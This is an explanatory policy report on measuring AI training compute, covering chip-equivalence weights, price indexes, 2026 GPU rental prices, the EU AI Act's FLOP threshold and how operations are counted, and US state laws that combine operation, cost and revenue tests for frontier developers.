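| Chip | 16-bit peak only | Datasheet weight | Measured weight | Datasheet relative to measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
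| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |

The percentages are relative to the measured weight, so the datasheet formula gives the MI300X a weight 74.2% higher than the one from KunlunMeta's tests, and the Ascend a weight 31.1% lower. Li and colleagues conclude that datasheets alone are not enough to determine how much computing a chip will deliver.

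Changing the formula's weights, which Li and colleagues admit come from industry experience and not from data, would not reconcile it with the measurements. The MI300X roughly equals or beats the H100 on all five datasheet figures, so no weighted average of them could bring it down to 0.89. The Ascend would reach 0.74 only if memory size, its best figure, had more than half the weight instead of a fifth. Huawei has never published specifications for that chip, and its arithmetic rate is an outside estimate, but the 6% margin is far too small to explain the gap. The remaining explanations are errors in the measurements or factors a datasheet doesn't cover, such as software and the choice of workload.

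Outsiders cannot tell which, because KunlunMeta has not published the workloads, raw results or test conditions. The company also benefits from a higher weight for Chinese chips, because it bills customers in these units and six of the ten servers at the site that Li and colleagues describe use Chinese chips. But it also has one server with AMD's chip, and the low weight for that chip gives it fewer units to bill.

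The differences partly cancel when KunlunMeta adds up its whole site. The ten servers hold 80 chips, which the company counts as 59.5 units. If it used datasheet weights throughout, the total would be 54.4, only 9% lower. If it used only peak 16-bit throughput, with the same 5% deduction for linking eight chips in a server, the total would be about 29. A developer with a similar fleet could therefore defend reporting either 59.5 or 29 "H100s". An audited report on compute use would have to publish its conversion ratios for this reason.

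KunlunMeta's total also mixes the methods, because three of the servers have no measurements and use datasheet weights instead. One of them contains AMD's MI308X, a version of the MI300X for China with 18% of the original's arithmetic rate but otherwise nearly the same specifications. Its datasheet weight is 1.12, so KunlunMeta counts it as more than the MI300X, which has a weight of 0.89. Li and colleagues warn that the two weights can't be used to rank the chips.

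The choice of reference chip also affects the results of a formula of this type. Against the H100, an Ascend 910B scores 0.51 and an H20 scores 0.75, which makes the Ascend worth 0.68 of an H20. If the H20 is the reference instead and the five weights stay the same, the Ascend is worth 1.31 H20s. The order reverses because the H20's arithmetic rate is so low that the Ascend's is 2.5 times as high. Li and colleagues require new weights after such a change, but someone has to choose those too. This is the index number problem, which economists encountered with computers 40 years ago.

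### The US computer price index

National accountants convert spending into quantities by dividing it by a price index. Until the mid-1980s, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP, assumed that computer prices did not change. A new computer that cost the same as an old one was therefore counted as the same quantity, even if it did several times the work.

The bureau worked with IBM on a replacement and introduced it at the end of 1985. Cole and colleagues (1986) explained the method in *Quality-Adjusted Price Indexes for Computer Processors and Selected Peripheral Equipment*. For processors, they fitted a regression of this form to the prices of many models over several years:

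log(price) = year effect + a × log(speed) + b × log(memory)

The coefficients a and b show how much more buyers paid for a faster machine or one with more memory. Suppose they were 0.8 and 0.2. A machine with twice the speed and the same memory would then be expected to cost 74% more. If it went on sale at the old machine's price, the index would record a price fall of about 43%. Economists call this a hedonic index. It takes its weights from what buyers paid, while the D-PIN formula takes them from its designers' judgement. (SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms transfers, has a related problem in putting values on weapons that nobody sells openly.)

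Cole and colleagues found that quality-adjusted processor prices fell by about 19% a year between 1972 and 1984. An index that only follows models on sale in two consecutive years fell less than half as fast, because it misses the improvement that arrives with each new model. The difference is large enough to change the measured history of investment. At 19% a year, prices drop by more than 90% in 12 years, so the same spending then buys over ten times as much computer.

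The growth economist Edward Denison objected that the accounts should measure capital by what it costs to produce. In his view, a computer that became more powerful without costing more to make benefited its users but did not count as more capital. Other critics doubted the measure of speed, millions of instructions per second, because an instruction on one machine can do more than an instruction on another. The study dealt with this by using only IBM and compatible processors, which run the same instructions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips do not, so this solution doesn't work for comparing them.

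The regression also infers quality from prices, which only works if buyers can choose freely between models. Ellen Dulberger, one of the IBM economists, found that processors built with older technology stayed on sale for a time at higher prices for the same performance. Shortages and export controls are likely to make this problem worse for AI chips. A regression that included Chinese sales of the H20 in 2024 would include the effect of a lack of legal alternatives in its estimate of the chip's quality.

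The index then distorted the bureau's figures for real GDP growth, which valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computers had been expensive in the base year, so as sales grew and prices fell sharply, the accounts valued new machines at the old, high prices and overstated growth. Karl Whelan, in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), calculated US growth for 1998 with different base years and got 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

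In 1996 the bureau switched to chained indexes, which compare each year with the one before using both years' prices, then multiply the yearly changes together. With chained quantities, the parts of GDP no longer sum exactly to the total. A chained measure of AI chips would have the same drawback, which is awkward for a report that has to divide a fixed stock of compute among uses.

Price series can disagree even after adjustment for quality. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel compared the official US producer price index for microprocessors with their own hedonic index. Between 2009 and 2013, their index fell by more than 40% a year, while the official one fell by less than 10% a year. They traced the gap to Intel, which had stopped cutting the list prices of old chips when it released new ones. The official index followed the prices of existing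 chips, so it showed little decline.

### Rents and performance per dollar

The most quoted price series for AI chips come from private firms and do not adjust for quality. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate hourly indexes for the H100, A100 and B200, each a weighted average of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and contract surveys. Because each index tracks a single chip model, quality stays roughly constant, and changes in the index mostly reflect changes in the market.

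The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The rent rose because demand grew faster than data centres were built, not because the chip had improved.

SemiAnalysis tracks this one-year price in a monthly index, introduced in *The Great GPU Shortage*. The Silicon Data series for on-demand rents rose by about half between January and August. The two don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and contracts. Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies now often require contracts of several years, with as much as 30% paid in advance, where customers could once rent without a long commitment. When CME Group (2026) announced its futures, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies could pay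 wildly different prices for exactly the same capacity.

Scarcity affects conversion ratios more when it raises some rents more than others, as it did in Silicon Data's figures. A B200 cost about 2.5 times as much to rent as an H100 in January and about 1.9 times as much in August, while the datasheet ratio stayed at 2.3. Suppose one developer has 22,000 H100s and another has 10,000 B200s. At January's rents, the B200s are worth 25,000 H100s and their owner is ahead. At August's rents, they are worth 19,000 and their owner is behind, although neither developer has bought or sold a chip.

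Over the same years, buyers of new chips have been getting more arithmetic for their money. The table divides each chip's peak 16-bit performance by the midpoint of its price range in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The GB200 figure is for one B200 chip in Nvidia's combined system, where the chip runs about 10% faster.

| Chip | Years of price estimate | Price | Peak operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
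| A100 | 2022–23 | $12,500 | 25 billion |
| H100 | 2025 | $26,000 | 38 billion |
| B200 in a GB200 system | 2024–25 | $37,500 | 66 billion |

These prices cover chips, not whole data centres, and the ranges are wide. But the direction of change is consistent with Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula, which assumes that computation per dollar improves by about 38% a year.

Renters did not share in that improvement in 2026. In August, a dollar spent renting a B200 bought about 20% more peak arithmetic than a dollar spent renting an H100, but about 20% less than a dollar spent renting an H100 in January. A developer who switched to the newer chip between those months would therefore have paid more for each operation. The depreciation formula would also have been wrong for owners, because it is based on chips steadily losing value, while the rent an H100 could earn rose by more than half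 in the year to October.

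## The EU AI Act: reporting operations

Renting enough H100s to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $14 million in January 2026 and about $21 million in August, assuming 40% utilisation. A law with a fixed dollar threshold would therefore have covered smaller models in August than in January. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by setting its threshold in operations.

### Thresholds, notification and records

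The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the central provision, *Article 51* (the European Commission's official copy, as amended to July 2026), regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, limit its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

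The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that enforces these duties. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission follows them in its enforcement. They add a lower figure of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose, and comes under the Act's basic duties, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count, because it can do only one thing.

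A developer has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, when it is already planning how many chips to use. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number of operations to two significant figures and describing how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life, since later training can take it over the threshold.

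Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires records of the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, but not of the cost.

Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to publish any of this information. They give the records to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, only on request. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in the records it receives. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some technical information, but the list in Annex XII of the Act does not include training compute. Every company could therefore comply with the Act and still score zero for compute in a public transparency index.

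Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the record-keeping duty unless the models pose systemic risk, so the developer of an open model trained with 5×10²⁴ FLOP may never have to record that figure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not these. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

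The Commission can demand information, test a model, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that, as enforcement began, the AI Office was adding 38 staff and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Training compute does not appear among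 the subjects. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A developer that understated its operations would probably be hard to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute, or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The AI Office can ask for records and interview staff, but it has no meter to read. (Some researchers propose chips that would count their own operations.)

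### What goes into the total

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the guidelines use cumulative compute, which covers nearly everything that made the model more capable.

| Developers count | Developers leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them |
| Generating training data that stays private, including samples they later discard | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
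| The training behind existing parameters that they merge or use as a starting point | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100, but if it abandons the whole data experiment, it counts none of them.

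The rules on teacher models partly allow the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues describe. A developer counts the operations a teacher uses to produce private training examples, but not the far larger number used to train the teacher. A developer that starts from the teacher's parameters instead of its outputs must count the teacher's training too.

Which operations count could decide whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses the threshold. The rule of thumb based on parameters and pretraining tokens gives 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below it. Training the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro would not count, because they were teachers. But the distillation itself would count, as would generating any private examples with the specialists and the attention arithmetic that the rule of thumb omits. Together these would probably add enough to reach the threshold.

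### One model, two estimates

Developers may use any reasonable method, and the guidelines describe two. The hardware-based approach calculates operations as chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation. The architecture-based approach counts operations from the model's design. For large models that use all their parameters for every token, this gives 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a developer trains such a model, with 100 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 days, and counters on the chips show 44% utilisation while training is running. All these values are invented.

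| Estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Architecture-based: 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0×10²⁴ |
| Hardware-based: 10,000 chips × 30 days × 10¹⁵ × 44% | 1.14×10²⁵ |
| Hardware-based, without 3 days when training had stopped | 1.03×10²⁵ |
| Hardware-based, also without repeated calculations | 9.4×10²⁴ |
| The same, plus generation of private training data | 1.06×10²⁵ |

The two simple estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The hardware estimate is too high for two reasons. First, crashes and restarts stopped the training for 3 of the 30 days, and the 44% applies only to the other 27. Second, the software repeated about 30% of each forward pass to save memory. The counters include this repeated arithmetic, but the guidelines exclude it, which lowers the estimate by another 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP.

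That leaves 9.4×10²⁴, still 4% above the architecture-based figure. The remaining difference comes from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which the formula ignores.

The last row adds the compute used to generate training data, which neither simple estimate covers. An older model with 200 billion parameters wrote 3 trillion tokens of private training data, and the developer kept one trillion of them as part of the 15 trillion. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so generating all 3 trillion adds 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. This takes the total past the threshold, and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 9.8×10²⁴ FLOP and it would not have to notify.

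Comparing the two approaches is a useful check only if utilisation is measured independently. Many developers calculate utilisation by working out the operations from parameters and tokens, then dividing by the number the chips could have performed at their peak rate. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula returns the architecture-based figure, so the two will agree even if both are wrong.

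A guessed utilisation is no better, as an example in the Commission's annex suggests. The annex justifies the 10²³ figure by estimating the compute of eight unnamed small models. For one language model with a billion parameters, it estimates 6.5×10²³ FLOP from 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. The model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total under the architecture formula, three times as many as any other language model on the list. The true utilisation was probably much lower, or some of the hours were spent on other work.

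The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 7.8×10²⁴ FLOP for a model that actually took just over the threshold of 10²⁵, or 1.4×10²⁵ for one that took just under, without breaking the rules. The margin probably does not excuse a developer who knowingly leaves out the generated data, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

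### Modified models

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of extra text takes more operations for a larger model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold.

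To apply the test, the company needs the original model's training compute, which the original developer doesn't have to tell it. If the company can't find or estimate the figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3×10²² FLOP otherwise. For example, if the original model took 6×10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 2×10²⁵ FLOP before it becomes the provider, while one that doesn't can use only a sixth as much.

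Chen and colleagues applied the hardware formula, stage by stage, to the model that Thomson Reuters built on an existing one. Their result, 4.6×10²³ FLOP, is below the 10²⁵ threshold. Their high utilisation values don't affect this conclusion, because even at 100% utilisation the chips could have done only 7.1×10²³ FLOP.

The one-third test is more sensitive to the choice of values. With Chen and colleagues' values, the modification exceeds a third of the original if the original took less than 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP. With a flat 30% utilisation, it does so only if the original took less than 6.3×10²³ FLOP. The comparison with 10²⁵ may also be incomplete, since under the guidelines, developers who start from existing parameters should include the compute used to train them.

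### Whether one operation is worth another

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the legal definition of an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. In programming, an assignment stores a value, so a literal reading would include copying a number, which neither of the Commission's formulas counts. It would also exclude arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer that found a way to train with them could argue that it had few operations to report.

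Number formats are a more practical problem, because the guidelines don't account for them. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and half as many with 8-bit numbers, so the same count can represent different amounts of hardware time and money.

Still, DeepSeek's tests for V3 suggest that the equal count is a reasonably good proxy for a model's capability at 8 bits. A much coarser format might need extra operations to reach the same result, which would raise the count without any gain in capability. The hardware-based approach has a separate weakness because the guidelines don't specify which format to use for the chip's peak rate. Choosing the wrong one can double an estimate, an error far outside the 30% margin.

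Differences in algorithms are much larger. Meta reported about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, somewhat less than the estimate from its chip-hours but nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, and performed at least as well. A regulator looking only at operations would presume that only the Llama model was dangerous.

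The gap also widens over time. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, three years of progress has the same effect as multiplying it by 16. A developer using 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 could then train a model as good as one that would have taken 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023. Matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 would take only about 6×10²³ FLOP. These figures are rough because the rate of progress is an estimate and may differ between abilities.

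Sara Hooker made an early version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that fixed thresholds would fail to pick out the risky models because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because small models often outperform much larger ones. By February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) was describing efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the EU threshold.

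Which way the threshold should move is less obvious. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. Training runs have been growing by 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, a threshold that was at the frontier in 2023 would now, three years later, be at about 1% of it. Under the Act's definition, this is a reason to raise the threshold. But for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the concern is a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms let developers reach that level with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

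The count excludes inference, the computing done when a model is used. A model may solve problems with 50,000 tokens that it cannot solve with 500, but its training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches obligations to inference. The EU rules do count inference when it produces private training data, so whether generating a text adds to the total depends on what the developer does with the text afterwards.

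This objection has become stronger as developers rely more on long reasoning. Adding inference to the total would not easily meet it, because a developer cannot know before training how much computing its customers will use. A total that included all use would also rise with a model's popularity. Risk probably depends more on how much computing a user can use on a single task.

### The threshold as a first filter

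Defenders of the threshold mostly accept that operations are a poor measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. They consider compute better than the alternatives for this first step because it correlates with capability, it is quantifiable and available early, and outsiders can partly verify it.

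Later defences of compute thresholds rely on the same features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours thresholds because they are objective and allow early intervention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that they can trigger an audit before a training run begins. Benchmarks cannot do this, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number.

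Timing seems to deserve more weight than objectivity. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP knows months ahead that the run will be far above the threshold, however it counts the compute. Near the threshold, the FLOP count is much less objective because it depends on what the developer includes and how it measures utilisation.

The Act also provides ways to correct the compute threshold's mistakes in both directions. If a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP but far from the most advanced, its developer can submit evidence such as benchmark results and ask the Commission to lift the classification. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't strengthen the request, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses the risk.

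The Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is the kind of model this power could cover. But the Commission first has to notice the model without a notification from its developer. The threshold is therefore least effective at catching models from unusually efficient developers, whose operation counts are also the least informative about their models.

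The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The July amendments left it at 10²⁵.

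The Act mentions training cost in one place, the criteria the Commission considers when designating a model. One criterion is the amount of computation, which can be given as a count of operations or indicated by the estimated cost, time or energy of training (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This helps when a developer has published a budget but no operation count. However, converting a budget to operations depends on rental prices. At 40% utilisation, $20 million of H100 time bought about 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP at January 2026 rents and about 9.5×10²⁴ at August rents, so the same budget could indicate a model on either side of the threshold.

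## US state laws: from operations and cost to revenue

American lawmakers now use dollar figures to help decide which AI developers a law covers. They first used only the number of computing operations, then added the cost of the computing, and now combine operations with a company's annual revenue.

### The tests

Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in any government's rules, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Biden signed the order in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025.

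By then California's legislature had passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing was also worth more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with the same two conditions (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

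California dropped the cost condition in its next attempt, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model by operations alone and places extra duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then rewrote RAISE to match. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, followed in July 2026.

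| Rule | Which models | Which developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, 2023 | Over 10²⁶ operations | No separate test | Revoked |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute | No separate test | Vetoed |
| RAISE as first passed, 2025 | The same pair, or distilled from such a model with over $5 million of compute | Over $100 million of compute across all frontier models | Rewritten by an amendment signed in March 2026 |
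| SB 53, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties over $500 million in revenue | Law |
| RAISE as amended, 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties over $500 million in revenue | Effective January 2027 |
| SB 315, 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties over $500 million in revenue | Effective January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The state texts count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers can't avoid the count by training with integers, as they could under the EU definition.

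Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments. In New York, the revenue test also determines whom the attorney general can fine, because the penalties in the amended act apply only to large developers.

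These laws depend on an operation count, but none of them requires developers to publish it. The report required by SB 53 includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If a developer publishes no report, outsiders therefore can't tell whether its model stayed below 10²⁶ operations or the developer ignored the law. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement with a regulator, but the acts list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though New York's regulator could ask for more. Auditors in Illinois will have access to unredacted documents, but their job is to check whether the developer met its safety duties, not to recount its operations.

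### Valuing compute at a market price

SB 1047 valued a developer's computing at the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training started, regardless of what the developer paid. At an average price of $2 per H100-hour, the bill would have valued a run of 52 million H100-hours at $104 million, even if the developer had negotiated a rate of $1.50 and paid $78 million.

The bill's standard price matters most for companies that own their chips. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rents were about twice their estimates for owned hardware. If the bill had used each developer's own costs, a company with its own data centres could have used roughly twice as much compute as a renter before reaching $100 million. The standard price applies equally to both, and it also removes the effect of differences in depreciation and in how companies spread their costs over the years.

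It doesn't remove differences in utilisation, so the bill would still have put a higher value on an inefficient run than on an efficient one.

The developer also had to work out the average itself, and the bill required only that the assessment be reasonable. It did not specify which chips to include, or whether to use on-demand rents or long contracts. New York's first version was slightly more specific, using published US prices and counting only the final training run. But published prices also vary widely. Silicon Data put the on-demand rent for an H100 at nearly $3 in August 2026, while Nebius listed $4.50 from October. 30 million H100-hours would cost nearly $90 million at the first price, which is below the threshold, and $135 million at the second, which is above it.

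SB 1047 used the same valuation for fines. For the most serious violations, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the market value of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that compute was worth $156 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $15.6 million. The amended RAISE Act caps fines at fixed amounts, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

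The bill's rules for cloud companies used a physical threshold. They applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their dense 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one.

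### Clark's conversion at 2026 prices

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the American and European thresholds to dollars in 2024. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed of 2×10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives 2.88×10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. He multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and other failures, for a total of $104 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost a tenth as much.

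The table repeats his calculation with 2026 rental prices. The B200 rows assume a dense 8-bit peak of 4.5×10¹⁵ operations per second and the same 40% utilisation.

| Chip and hourly rent | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 (Clark, 2024) | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| H100 at $3 (August 2026) | $15.6 million | $156 million |
| H100 at $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $23.4 million | $234 million |
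| B200 at $5.65 (August 2026) | $13.1 million | $131 million |
| B200 at $8.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $19.7 million | $197 million |

H100s still rented for about $2 in January 2026, so almost all of the increase came that year. The newer B200 was cheaper per operation than the H100 in both months, but at August's rent it still cost a quarter more per operation than Clark's H100s did in 2024.

Clark's assumed utilisation is optimistic for 8-bit training. DeepSeek-V3 achieved about 1.2×10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, less than half his rate. At V3's rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 81 million chip-hours and cost $243 million at $3 an hour, before any allowance for failures. Clark's estimate also depends on the chip. Before his allowance for failures, 10²⁶ operations cost $69 million on the H100 and $119 million on the older A100, which he priced at $0.80 an hour with 60% utilisation.

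The 2023 federal order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By Clark's method, that much computing cost about $104,000 in 2024, which many university laboratories could afford.

Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than its lawmakers had expected, since many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. Consistent with this prediction, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) later estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

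### Why paired tests drift apart

SB 1047's two conditions matched almost exactly in 2024, when 10²⁶ operations cost $104 million by Clark's method. They could not stay matched, because one condition was a fixed amount of computing and the other depended on its price. When a law requires both, the limit that actually applies is:

effective limit = the larger of 10²⁶ and ($100 million ÷ cost per operation)

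At $4.50 an hour, $100 million buys only 4.3×10²⁵ operations on H100s. All models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would then cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition would not exclude any of them.

If computing gets cheaper, the cost condition determines which models the law covers. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula assumes that computation per dollar improves by 38% a year. Starting from Clark's price, $100 million would then buy 4.8×10²⁶ operations after five years, so a developer could train with more than four times the stated 10²⁶ without coming under the law. The bill also raised the $100 million every year with California's consumer price index. With general inflation of 3%, the limit after five years would be about $116 million, or 5.6×10²⁶ operations. Indexing to consumer prices suits a threshold meant to stay constant in real terms, but here it would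 have widened the gap between the two conditions, because the price of computing was expected to fall while other prices rose.

The law blog Inside Global Tech noted that a state agency could have updated the operation count from 2027, but not the dollar figure. The agency could therefore have excluded more models by raising the count. But if it had lowered the count to 3×10²⁵ to cover developers that train more efficiently, a model of that size would still have fallen outside the law, because its cost of about $47 million at August 2026 rents would have been below the dollar figure.

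The bill's second pair of conditions gave a developer's duties to any company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using at least 3×10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The two thresholds were never equivalent. By Clark's method, that many operations already cost $31 million in 2024, so the dollar condition would have mattered only if prices had fallen by two thirds. The bill also counted a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it therefore left out a copy with $1 million of fine-tuning, which was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of one.

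### From compute cost to revenue

New York's original definition of a "large developer" was also partly redundant. It required a developer to have trained at least one frontier model and to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A developer that had trained a frontier model from scratch automatically met the spending condition, because a model's compute had to cost more than $100 million for it to count as frontier.

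The spending condition mattered only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled from others. A distilled model could qualify with $5 million of compute, so such a company could have needed as many as twenty to reach $100 million. The distillation clause was probably more useful for covering the smaller models of companies already under the law than for covering a newcomer that cheaply copied a leading model.

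Its definition of distillation was also narrow, requiring the teacher to be a frontier model larger than the student. DeepSeek-V3 would not have qualified, even though its compute was worth $5.6 million at the company's assumed rental price, just above the dollar limit. Its teacher, a model of the R1 series, had the same number of parameters and had used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based developer test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum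 fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Aligning with California seems to have been the main reason for the new test, since a developer could then use one set of definitions in both states.

Revenue also has practical advantages. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue does well on the first two criteria because the law uses the previous calendar year's figure. A company knows in January whether it counts as large, without estimating utilisation or choosing an average rent. Outsiders can easily verify the figure if the company publishes audited accounts, but many AI developers are private. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the operation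 count by regulation.

Developers have had much less guidance at the federal level. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal from the advocacy group ARI, reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

### Regulating companies instead of models

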